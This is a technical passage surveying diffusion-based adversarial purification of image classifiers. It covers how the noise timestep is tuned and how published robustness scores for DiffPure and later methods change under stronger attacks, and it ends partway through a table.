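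*NADD* shows ImageNet reconstructions at rising noise levels, including a panda with a bamboo stick. The type of diffusion model that DiffPure uses loses fine details such as the stick from σ = 4, and at σ = 16 the panda's structure is no longer recognisable. If these values refer to pixels from −1 to 1, as is usual for such models, they correspond to about steps 530 and 740 on the linear schedule. These steps roughly agree with both estimates, although a panda is an easy case because few other animals look like one. A newer model, EDM2, degrades at lower noise levels unless *NADD*'s correction keeps its output near the input.

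### Why the change is sudden

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sharp drop with artificial data built like a tree. A class determines its parts, each part determines smaller parts, and so on down to the smallest pieces, which receive the noise. An ideal denoiser works its way back up. If it gives the correct value of each piece a probability p, the probability one level higher is on average

p′ = [pˢ + f · (m − 1)/(mv − 1) · (1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f · (1 − pˢ)]

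Each part has s pieces, each piece has v possible values, and there are m ways to build each part. The rules allow a fraction f of all combinations.

One of the paper's examples has ten levels, with s = 2, v = 32, m = 8 and f = 0.25. Applying the formula ten times to a starting probability of 0.35 gives the correct class a probability of about 97%. Starting from 0.25 gives about 3%, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. Above a threshold near 0.3, neighbouring pieces correct each other's errors, and below it the errors build up from level to level.

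The tree data reproduces the pattern in the ImageNet experiment, including the survival of small details, although no one has proved that photographs follow such rules. The pattern did not appear when Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the test on simpler data, two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions. The class changed about 0.6 of the way through the process, but similarity in all the layers fell at the same time.

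### Similar classes and higher resolutions

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, use a test that a defender could borrow. They stop the denoising partway, copy the sample, continue denoising both copies with different random noise, and check whether they end in the same class. The copies almost always agree if little noise remains when they split, but only half the time if a lot remains and the data has two equally common classes.

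For two Gaussian clusters, the threshold falls where two purified versions of the same noised image agree about 77.5% of the time. This corresponds to the two-point example at σ = 1, where the chance of returning to the right point is also 77.5% (100% − 22.5%). The two rates match because, if the reverse process is exact, the original image is itself a random draw from the clean images compatible with the noised one. A purified image then matches the original's class as often as two purified images match each other. A defender can therefore noise a clean image once, denoise it twice, and estimate how often purification changes the class at any timestep, without knowing the correct label. The equality doesn't hold for attacked images, where both runs may agree on the attacker's label.

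An uneven mix of classes or a biased classifier can also inflate the agreement score, because two unrelated samples will often get the same label. If 94% of the faces in a dataset had no glasses, for instance, two unrelated faces would agree about 89% of the time. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) runs the same test but corrects for this chance agreement.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CelebA-HQ with a classifier that decided only whether a face wore glasses. Standard accuracy was 93.9% at t* = 0.4 and 93.8% at t* = 0.5, the timestep at which a typical ImageNet image changes class. The answer to a yes-or-no question about a face may well survive more noise than a label chosen from 1,000 classes. But if few of the faces wore glasses, a purifier that removed every pair could score almost as well. Nie and colleagues report similar results for smiling, which is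 probably more evenly split, so imbalance may not fully explain the high accuracy.

The theory gives a reason to expect similar classes to fail first. Biroli and colleagues derive the threshold as

α · Λ = 1

where Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which it varies most, and that direction is assumed to separate the two classes. When Λ is large, the threshold noise level is close to √Λ. For two clusters it is proportional to the distance between their centres, so classes half as far apart can take only half the noise. On ImageNet, the difference between two breeds of dog should therefore disappear well before the difference between a dog and a truck. The authors checked their predictions on subsets of four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a threshold for two classes is likely to be too generous for a dataset with hundreds of similar ones.

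Higher resolution raises the limit. Λ typically grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, so doubling an image's width and height quadruples Λ and doubles the noise that the class can take. On the linear schedule, doubling the noise at t* = 0.15 raises t* to about 0.27.

How much the defender gains from a larger image depends on the threat model. Under a fixed ℓ∞ budget, doubling the width and height also doubles the maximum perturbation length, so the noise needed to hide the attack rises along with the noise the image can take before its label changes. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget, the maximum perturbation length stays the same, so the defender has a wider range of noise levels to choose from. This assumes the added pixels mostly repeat information already in the smaller image. If two classes differ only in fine detail, a larger image may help much less.

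## Tuning one fixed timestep to a stated attack budget

Neither limit gives a usable number for the timestep t*, so defenders find one by trial. They build the defence at several timesteps, attack each version, and keep the one whose scores they prefer. On CIFAR-10 this led to t* = 0.1 for one kind of attack and 0.075 for another. Switching between these values changes standard accuracy by about two points and robust accuracy by about four, and the difference in robust accuracy is not much larger than its measurement error.

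### The procedure

The defender first fixes the threat model, which covers both the attack budget and what the attacker knows, because the best timestep depends on both. In *LightPure*, which presents a purifier for devices such as drones, Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) consider white-box attackers, black-box attackers and attackers who know only the classifier. They regard the last kind as the most realistic for such devices.

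Nie and colleagues ran that attack on CIFAR-10. They prepared ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 against the classifier alone, then passed the attacked images through DiffPure at t* = 0.1. Robust accuracy was 89.6%, about the same as the standard accuracy of 89.0%, so the perturbations did no measurable harm. When AutoAttack targeted the whole defence, robust accuracy was 70.6%. A defender who expected only the weaker attacker could probably use a smaller timestep and keep more standard accuracy, but it is unclear how much smaller, because Nie and colleagues ran this test at only one timestep for each budget.

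Next, at each candidate timestep, the defender measures standard accuracy on clean images, then runs the attack from scratch and measures robust accuracy. Reusing perturbations from another timestep would overstate robust accuracy, because the attacker optimised them against a different purifier.

Finally, the defender chooses a timestep from the results. The simplest rule is to take the one with the highest robust accuracy. For one of its settings, *NADD* also requires standard accuracy to stay above 90%. Under that rule, DiffPure on CIFAR-10 would have to use a timestep of 0.075, where its standard accuracy is 91.0%, even against an attack for which 0.1 gives higher robust accuracy. Defenders can also weight the two accuracies by how often they expect attacks.

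Sweeping the timestep takes a lot of compute. Nie and colleagues needed 10.6 seconds on a V100 graphics card to purify and classify one CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds without the purifier, and an attack repeats the purification thousands of times. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one A100 card for a single PGD+EOT experiment that backpropagated through 30 network calls. Testing five timesteps at that rate would take about seven weeks, which is probably why published sweeps are coarse and use few images.

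### DiffPure's sweep on CIFAR-10

Nie and colleagues varied the timestep t* for three attacks on one WideResNet-28-10 classifier: AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and StAdv, which shifts pixels, with a bound of 0.05. Standard accuracy fell steadily as t* increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a different t* for each attack.

A simple identity explains this shape. Let S be the standard accuracy at a given timestep, R the robust accuracy, and k the ratio of the two. Then

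R = S · k

and k is roughly the share of correctly labelled images that the attack fails to change. More noise raises k and lowers S. Robust accuracy peaks where the two effects cancel, which is where a small increase in t* raises k by the same percentage as it lowers S. The peak therefore comes before the attack has stopped working, and usually well before the noise has destroyed most labels.

In their sweep, Nie and colleagues report the best timestep as 0.075 for ℓ∞, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for StAdv. But their main results reverse the first two, using 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2. Lee and Kim's description of DiffPure's settings matches the values in the main results.

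The description of the sweep probably swaps the first two values. Nie and colleagues explain that stronger perturbations need more noise, and that the ℓ2 attack perturbs the image least. This explanation and the maximum lengths of the two perturbations, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.74 for ℓ∞, both fit a smaller timestep for ℓ2. In their BPDA+EOT results for ℓ∞, k rises by 7.5% between 0.075 and 0.1 while S falls by only 2.2%, so robust accuracy is higher at 0.1. These results also suggest a swap, though not conclusively, because the sweep used a different attack. A defender who copies 0.075 for ℓ∞ from the text is probably copying an error.

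### The published settings

The table lists the timesteps used for DiffPure's main results, with σ given for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The CelebA-HQ robust accuracies were measured against BPDA+EOT, and the others against AutoAttack, except for the StAdv score.

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | t* | σ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
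| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.0 and StAdv 0.05, one at a time | 0.125 | 0.21 | 88.2% | 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| CelebA-HQ, glasses or not | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 93.9% | 89.5% |
| CelebA-HQ, glasses or not | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling or not | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 89.8% | 55.7% |
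| CelebA-HQ, smiling or not | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 87.6% | 59.1% |

These scores date from 2022 and are most useful as a record of how the timesteps were compared. Lee and Kim later measured a robust accuracy of only 46.8% for the setting in the first row.

Khalili and colleagues summarise DiffPure's choices as 7.5% to 15% of the full process, depending on the dataset. This is right for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but DiffPure used 40% and 50% for the face classifiers. Robust accuracy on faces was higher at 50% than at 40%, so the best value for that attack may be above 50%.

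ImageNet has a larger timestep than CIFAR-10 even though its per-pixel budget is half as large. Its images are larger, so the maximum perturbation has 3.5 times the L2 norm, while σ is only 1.5 times as large. The ImageNet setting therefore adds less noise relative to the size of the full perturbation.

Larger images can also tolerate more noise, so t* = 0.15 is workable, though it may not be the best value. Nie and colleagues published no sweep for ImageNet, and the diffusion model, the classifier and the number of classes all differ from those for CIFAR-10. The ratio k is about 60% on ImageNet and 79% on CIFAR-10, so the attack still changes a much larger share of the correct labels on ImageNet.

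The row with three attacks is the closest in the table to a general-purpose setting. It suggests that a compromise timestep need not lower the score much, since the ℓ∞ score of 70.0% at 0.125 is close to the 70.6% at 0.1, although the classifiers differ. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0% against those attacks, but only 19.2% against the ℓ2 attack and 4.8% against StAdv. DiffPure handles unfamiliar attacks far better. However, Nie and colleagues call their method agnostic to the threat model while using a different timestep for each set of attacks, which a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot do.

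### What a larger timestep costs and gains

The BPDA+EOT results for CIFAR-10 show the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy clearly because only the timestep changes. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowers standard accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raises ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. The larger timestep therefore causes about 201 more mistakes per 10,000 clean images and prevents about 397 per 10,000 attacked images.

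Which timestep is better depends on the mix. If a share q of the inputs are attacked, the overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · S + q · R

The next table applies this to both timesteps and to the same type of classifier without a purifier. *TARO* lists a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% for the classifier without a purifier.

| Share of inputs attacked | No purifier | t* = 0.075 | t* = 0.1 |
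|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| 34% | 62.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.4% | 81.4% |

The two timesteps break even when about 34% of inputs are attacked. In general, the break-even share is q = c / (c + g), where c is the standard accuracy lost and g is the robust accuracy gained. For most systems, an attack share of one third is implausibly high, so by this measure 0.075 is the better setting even against the ℓ∞ attack. If fewer than about 5% of inputs are attacked, the defender would do better with no purifier.

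But the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, and one chosen by an attacker may be much worse than an ordinary one. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even share for the two timesteps falls from 34% to about 5%. Past traffic is also a poor guide to q, because an attacker can decide how many attacked images to send, perhaps after learning which timestep the defender uses. A defender who cannot estimate either q or the relative harm may reasonably set a minimum for standard accuracy instead.

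The break-even point also depends on the classification task, even with the same images, purifier and attack budget. On CelebA-HQ, raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers standard accuracy by 2.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.4 points when the classifier detects smiles, so the break-even share is 39%. When it detects glasses, standard accuracy falls by 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rises by 1.2 points.

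### Drawing the timestep at random

A defender can vary t* instead of fixing it. Nie and colleagues tried drawing it uniformly at random for each purification, from a range centred on 0.1, to give the attacker one more source of randomness to average over. They tested this on CIFAR-10 against the random version of AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Half-width of the range | Range of t* | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
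|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 only | 89.02 ± 0.21% | 70.64 ± 0.39% |
| 0.015 | 0.085 to 0.115 | 88.86 ± 0.22% | 72.14 ± 1.45% |
| 0.025 | 0.075 to 0.125 | 88.04 ± 0.33% | 69.21 ± 2.74% |

Nie and colleagues suggest that there may be a best amount of randomness as well as a best timestep. The evidence is thin, because the 1.5-point gain at the narrower range is about the size of the variation between runs. That variation also grows sevenfold from the first row to the last, so adding randomness would make robustness less predictable and might not improve it.

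The standard accuracies are more informative because, with no attacker involved, a random timestep's standard accuracy is just the average over its range. Standard accuracy falls as t* grows, so in the widest range the half below 0.1 should average at least 89.02%. For the whole range to average 88.04%, the half above 0.1 can average no more than about 87.1%. That drop below 89.02% is at least twice what extending the slope between 0.075 and 0.1 would predict, so on this classifier overshooting 0.1 seems to do more harm than undershooting it.

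Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, give up the fixed timestep. They argue that the results of diffusion purification depend heavily on t*, which is hard to tune in practice. Their method, ScoreOpt, adjusts the image repeatedly. Each time, it draws a noise level at random from a range, adds that much noise, denoises the result in one step, and moves the image towards the denoised version.

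This replaces one number with two, the ends of the noise range, which Zhang and colleagues keep low to preserve detail. The old trade-off also returns in other parameters. In the simplest version, too many adjustments pull the image towards a generic picture, and both accuracies drop. A penalty for moving away from the input protects standard accuracy but greatly reduces robust accuracy, and the result depends strongly on the penalty's weight. Their preferred version instead compares denoised copies of the current image and the input, and is much less sensitive to that weight. Its accuracies also level off as the adjustments continue, so the defender has less to tune but must still choose a noise range.

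### Where tuning goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to use the same images to choose the timestep and to report the final score. Nie and colleagues probably used the same 512 test images for the sweep and the main results. Suppose five timesteps were equally good and each score had an independent error of two points. The highest score would then overstate the true accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because an unusually easy set of images raises all five scores together.

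The remedy is to choose t* on one set of images and report the score on another. Neither set should come from the training data, because both the diffusion model and the classifier were trained on it. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so plenty remain after setting 512 aside. The obstacle is the compute needed to attack them.

Published error bars can also understate the uncertainty. Lee and Kim report the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images, which captures the randomness of the defence and the attack but not of the choice of images. For DiffPure's standard accuracy on ImageNet, Nie and colleagues measured 67.8 ± 0.4% on the full test set, while Lee and Kim measured 71.5 ± 0.7% on their subset. The 3.7-point gap is several times either error bar. Differences in the code may explain some of it, but the sampling error on 512 images is about two points by itself.

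Comparing two timesteps on the same images is more precise than comparing scores from different images, because only images that change from right to wrong or back add to the error. If 10% of the 512 images changed in this way, the standard error of the four-point gain under BPDA+EOT would be about 1.4 points. Moving the gain up or down by that much would put the break-even share between 27% and 44%. If 20% of the images changed, the standard error would be about two points and the range wider. Nie and colleagues report only the totals, so a reader cannot tell which case applies. A defender running a new sweep could avoid this problem by saving the result for each image.

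A comparison between defences is less reliable when only one of them has been tuned. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Lee and Kim compare their defence with DiffPure at t* = 0.075 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffPure used that timestep for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and Lee and Kim show no timestep sweep for SVHN. Their defence came out 15 points ahead in robust accuracy, and some of that lead may come from the timestep they chose for DiffPure.

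More images would not remove Lee and Kim's objection that a purifier's settings cannot in general be properly validated. Taken literally, the objection is a little too strong, because a defender can always attack held-out images and choose the timestep that does best. But such a test validates the timestep for that attack at that budget, and gives little evidence about untried attacks. Adversarial training has the same weakness, which purification was supposed to avoid. Tuning the timestep brings some of it back, although a single number leaves much less room to overfit than the weights of a whole classifier.

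### Timesteps in 2025 and 2026

Step 100 was still a common reference point for CIFAR-10 in 2025. Liu and Wei took many of their measurements at that step, and Sun and colleagues used DiffPure at it for comparison. Two methods from 2026 do not rely on a single small timestep, but both have a setting that depends on the threat model.

*NADD* adds far more noise than DiffPure, then corrects the denoising to keep the image near the input. On CIFAR-10, it tests initial noise levels from σ = 0.5 to σ = 32. Robust accuracy peaks at σ = 16 for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and standard accuracy hardly changes. These σ values are not timestep indices, and they probably assume pixels scaled from −1 to 1. On that scale, DiffPure's t* = 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.34.

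The sensitive setting in *NADD* is the noise level at which the correction stops and the denoiser runs without it. If the correction never stops, robust accuracy is close to zero, because the correction rebuilds the attacker's perturbation. If it stops too early, standard accuracy falls. *NADD* uses levels of 0.585 for ℓ∞ and 0.434 for ℓ2, which correspond to about steps 167 and 127 on the linear schedule. These are not very far from DiffPure's 100 and 75, and the ratio between the two noise levels is almost the same as in DiffPure, so the stopping level seems to play the same role as t*.

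*NADD* may also repeat DiffPure's slip. It states that fresh noise during denoising helps mostly against ℓ∞ attacks and soon becomes harmful against ℓ2 attacks. Yet it recommends a setting of 8 for ℓ2 and only 2 for ℓ∞, which looks reversed.

*TARO* denoises each image at two or more noise levels and combines the results. With two levels, it moves the image towards

u_high + γ · (u_low − u_high)

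where u_high is the image denoised from the higher noise level and u_low the one from the lower. The number γ, called the correction strength, does much of the work of t*. A small γ relies on the high-noise result, which keeps less of the attack but also less of the picture, and a larger γ brings back detail. The table shows part of the sweep on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 and 0.5.

| γ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
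|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 73.6% | 57.5% |
| 1.0 | 91.5% | 85.9% | 63.4% |
| 1.5 | 93.1% | 87.0% | 69.3% |
| 2.0 | 93.0% | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| 3.0 | 91.5% | 55.8% | 66.3% |

The best γ is 1.5 for ℓ∞ and 2.0 for ℓ2. Using the ℓ2 value against an ℓ∞ attack would lose about seven points, more than DiffPure lost under BPDA+EOT by using 0.075 instead of 0.1. As with the other two methods, the best setting for the ℓ2 attack puts more weight on the low-noise result. *TARO* recommends choosing γ on validation data, separately for each threat model.

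That dependence may be avoidable. When *TARO* adds a penalty for disagreement between the two denoised images, γ = 1.5 becomes the best tested value for both attacks, with robust accuracies of 87.8% for ℓ∞ and 89.1% for ℓ2. The sweep used a fairly light attack, with 20 steps and an approximate gradient, so the best values could change under a heavier one. Some of the paper's heavier tests use only 128 or 64 images, and their sampling error of about three or four percentage points is too large to tune γ with any confidence.

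## Checking the timestep against stronger and different attacks

An attack can be stronger because it has a larger budget ε or because it finds more damaging perturbations within the same budget. A timestep t* tuned against one attack may be wrong if either changes. On CIFAR-10, better attacks cut DiffPure's robust accuracy by about a third without a larger budget, and in one sweep with such an attack, the best timestep was 200, twice DiffPure's choice. On ImageNet, a better attack lowered the scores but did not change the best timestep.

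### Better attacks at the same budget

Lee and Kim repeated DiffPure's main CIFAR-10 test, with t* = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under PGD+EOT, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

A smaller test supports Lee and Kim's doubts about the numerical solver behind the adjoint method. They gave the purifier a deterministic denoiser with ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy was 70.47% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 35.96% when it used exact ones. The defence was the same in both runs, so the adjoint gradients must have been poor.

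The surrogate works better when the attacker divides the denoising into more steps. Robust accuracy was 46.84% with 20 steps in the shortened run, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four. If memory limits the attacker to four steps, the same defence can therefore appear about 16 points more robust than it does with 20.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack algorithm. Lee and Kim measured 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD+EOT. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the two attacks gave 81.70% and 79.45%, so neither lowered accuracy below the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had measured.

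Later evaluations mostly computed the gradient exactly. *DiffAttack* (2023) and Li and colleagues saved memory by storing only part of the computation and recomputing the rest. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in earlier code of this kind, including rounding that made the time steps differ between the forward and backward computations. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticized EOT for averaging gradients over noise draws. Different draws can be vulnerable to different perturbations, so their gradients partly cancel. Its attack therefore concentrates on draws that share a weakness.

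| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* | Exact | 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected code | 48.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Approximate, weighted by noise draw | 42.5% |

The last five figures agree fairly well, given sampling errors of two or three points and some differences in classifier and denoiser. The figures for ℓ2 attacks do not agree as well. At t* = 0.075 and a budget of 0.5, *DiffAttack* measured 64.06%, whereas Lee and Kim had measured 79.45% with the same type of classifier. A comparison of the best timesteps for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is therefore less reliable than it appears from the original scores.

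### Whether a better attack moves the best timestep

Robust accuracy equals standard accuracy S times k, where k is roughly the share of correct labels that survive the attack. At t* = 0.1, k was 79% in DiffPure's own evaluation and 52% in Lee and Kim's. A lower k can rise further, so the gain in k from extra noise can offset a larger loss of S. This is a reason to expect the best timestep to be higher under a better attack, but it doesn't guarantee it.

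Lee and Kim varied t* from 30 to 300 steps under PGD+EOT at 8/255. Standard accuracy fell as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose until step 200 and then fell. The noise level σ is about twice as high at step 200 as at step 100. Between those steps, robust accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43% with the random denoiser and from 37.15% to 51.29% with the deterministic one, so the random denoiser's lead had disappeared by step 200.

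The 5.7-point gain with the random denoiser is probably real. Even if 30% of the 512 images switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points.

But the purifier in this sweep used only five denoising steps, whereas DiffPure uses about 100 at t* = 0.1. One advantage of using so few steps is that the attacker can compute exact gradients at every timestep. If memory limited the attacker to a 20-step surrogate, each surrogate step would cover twice as much of the process at timestep 200 as at timestep 100. The attack would probably get weaker as t* rose, making larger timesteps look more robust than they are.

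Five-step results may not carry over to the full purifier. Li and colleagues kept the noise at step 100 and changed only the number of denoising steps. With the random denoiser, cutting them from 100 to five lowered standard accuracy from 90.49% to 68.75% and robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%. With the deterministic denoiser, both barely changed. Lee and Kim reported 44.77% robust accuracy with five random steps, more than 13 points above Li and colleagues' figure for nominally the same setting, so the details of the shortened denoiser seem to matter more than the difference between steps 100 and 200. Step 200 is worth testing on a full-length purifier, but the evidence doesn't yet justify adopting it.

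A weak attack doesn't always favour less noise, either. Lee and Kim also compared PGD+EOT with AutoAttack across the sweep and found that the gap in robust accuracy widened as t* increased, so accuracy under AutoAttack must still have been rising where accuracy under PGD+EOT peaked. In that experiment, a defender who tuned on AutoAttack would have chosen at least as much noise as one who tuned on PGD+EOT, the stronger attack, and possibly too much.

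*DiffAttack* gives the clearest numbers for ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| Step of 1,000 | σ, pixels from 0 to 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 71.88% | 12.46% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 68.75% | 24.62% | 36% |
| 150 | 0.26 | 67.79% | 28.13% | 41% |
| 200 | 0.36 | 65.62% | 26.83% | 41% |

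The best tested timestep is still DiffPure's 150, although robust accuracy there is 12.8 points below DiffPure's original score. By step 200, k has stopped rising, and more noise only lowers standard accuracy. The 1.3 points between steps 150 and 200 are within the sampling error, so the true peak could be at either or somewhere in between. Step 50 is clearly too low. (The standard accuracy at step 150 is identical to the one Nie and colleagues measured on the full test set, so it may not come from the same images as the other three.)

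On CIFAR-10, *DiffAttack* also found that a moderate timestep gave the highest robust accuracy and that the small timesteps favoured by some earlier purifiers were vulnerable. It explains this vulnerability by noting that a short purification makes the attacker's gradients easier to compute. If so, part of the robustness gained from a larger t* comes from making the attack harder to run, and better attacks may remove that part.

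In a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, *Purify++* (2023) replaced DiffPure's noising process with a variance-exploding one and found similar robust accuracy at nearly every timestep. This could mean that the purifier is insensitive to t*. It could also mean that the attack was too weak to reveal differences between timesteps, and MNIST is a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

Most of the other evaluations don't settle whether the old timesteps were wrong. Li and colleagues, Kassis and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all reported lower scores for DiffPure, which is evidence that the old scores were too high, but their main comparisons of attacks don't vary the timestep.

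### Attacks that ignore the purifier

The weakest test attacks the classifier alone and then purifies the result. The ℓ∞ version did no measurable harm to DiffPure on CIFAR-10, and Nie and colleagues found the same pattern for ℓ2 attacks (90.37%) and for ImageNet (67.01%). In each case k is about 1, so adding more noise would not help. A defender who tuned t* on this attack would lower it to improve standard accuracy until k began to fall, and would end up with too little noise to defend against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

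Attacking the purifier alone also overstates robustness. When Nie and colleagues looked for perturbations that changed the purified image as much as possible, regardless of its label, robust accuracy at t* = 0.1 was 85.04%. Attacking the purifier and classifier together with the same algorithm reduced it to 75.91%.

They also tried the Square attack, which searches for a perturbation using only the defence's outputs, without gradients. Robust accuracy was 85.42%, higher than under the gradient attacks, and they took this as a sign that their gradients were sound. This check was not enough to reveal the problem, because a gradient attack can do better than a search without gradients and still be far from the best available, as the later drop to about 47% showed.

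BPDA is a less extreme case because it ignores the purifier only when computing the gradient. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works well against blurring or JPEG compression, whose output stays close to the input, but badly against diffusion, which substantially changes even clean images. Even so, BPDA doesn't always favour the smaller timestep, as DiffPure's results at 0.075 and 0.1 showed.

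Tuning on BPDA can also lead to a very poor choice of settings other than t*, such as guidance in GDMP. GDMP purifies an image in four short passes and can use guidance to pull the image back towards the input during denoising. Like a smaller t*, guidance preserves more of the picture but also more of the attack. Lee and Kim tested two kinds of guidance on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD+EOT |
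|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA, using structural similarity raises standard accuracy by six points and lowers robust accuracy by about one point. Under the better attack, it lowers robust accuracy by 31.6 points. A defender who lowers t* after seeing little harm under BPDA could also lose far more robust accuracy under a better attack.

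### Other budgets and other kinds of perturbation

Tuning t* at one ε and then testing it at others would show how well the defense works when the defender has assumed the wrong budget. None of the evaluations above does quite this, but two keep the purifier fixed while changing the ℓ∞ budget. The scores below are for a WideResNet-70-16 classifier on CIFAR-10. The adjoint-gradient column comes from the comparison in *DiffAttack*.

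| Budget | Adjoint gradients | *DiffAttack* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 81.3% | 75.0% | 66.6% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.3% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 80.6% | 70.3% | 74.5% |

Doubling the ℓ∞ budget lowers accuracy by ten points in the first column and by 24 to 30 points in the other two. A poor attack therefore hides much of the harm from a larger budget, and a defender who relied on adjoint gradients would have thought that a wrong guess about ε would do fairly little harm.

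The table doesn't show how much is lost by using the wrong timestep, because nobody retuned t* at 4/255. Under the linear schedule, keeping the noise in the same proportion to the perturbation would mean lowering t* from step 100 to about 49 when the budget halves and raising it to about 190 when it doubles. These values are only arithmetic starting points, and the best timesteps may differ.

DiffPure's run at t* = 0.125 with a ResNet-50 classifier is the closest test of one timestep across kinds of perturbation. Its lowest score against the three attacks was 55.0%, on StAdv. A classifier trained specifically against StAdv scored 53.9% on that attack and almost zero on the other two. Among the methods designed for unfamiliar attacks, the best worst-case score was 34.1%. So one timestep can work against several kinds of attack, at least by the standards of 2022.

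It is harder to judge how well this timestep works. Nie and colleagues tested no other timestep on the ResNet-50, so we don't know how much the compromise lowers the scores. They also used the gradients that later proved too weak. In Lee and Kim's tests, correcting the gradients lowered the ℓ∞ score by about 24 points but left the ℓ2 score unchanged, so the near-tie between the two at 0.125 (70.0% and 70.9%) may not hold under a better attack.

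Some attacks don't use a pixel budget. Kassis and colleagues instead limited the change by LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, and searched for smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even when the defence purified each image many times and took a majority vote. StAdv, the usual test beyond pixel budgets, could not defeat the voting defence without visible changes, so testing with StAdv alone would have missed this weakness. *TARO* also reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a DiffPure variant under this kind of attack, though its own method held up much better.

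More noise probably wouldn't solve this. Noise hides fine detail first and broad variations in brightness and colour last, and these smooth perturbations are broad variations. A timestep large enough to hide them would probably also hide much of the object. This is a guess, because Kassis and colleagues kept DiffPure's original settings.

### Attackers who can try again

Because purification is random, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one run misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues note that a single success is enough in some cases, such as logging in. They scored DiffPure by the share of images it labelled correctly in all of ten runs. Under their attack at 8/255, it scored 22.66%, compared with an average of 42.54% over single runs. Kassis and colleagues used a different attack and found that 17.19% of images were labelled correctly in all ten runs.

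In Wang and colleagues' test, DiffPure classified unattacked images correctly 90.98% of the time on average, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly in all ten runs. The second figure is roughly the highest robust accuracy DiffPure could reach at this timestep if all ten runs must be correct, however weak the attack. More noise generally makes the purified images vary more, so it may well lower this ceiling, and a defender who expects repeated attempts might prefer a smaller t* than the single-run scores suggest. But more noise also weakens each attempt, and these evaluations include no published sweep that shows which effect is larger.

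Majority voting prevents one unlucky run from deciding the label. Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 39.45% with ten votes, compared with 48.05% for a single run. The voting figure is lower because the attack on that defence ran for up to 100 steps, while the attack on the single-run defence ran for only ten.

### Classifiers that are already robust

Adding no noise may work best if the classifier has had adversarial training. Lee and Kim put the purifier in front of two such classifiers and attacked the combination with PGD+EOT at 8/255. The first classifier was trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. The second is stronger and was trained with generated images.

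| Timestep | TRADES | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
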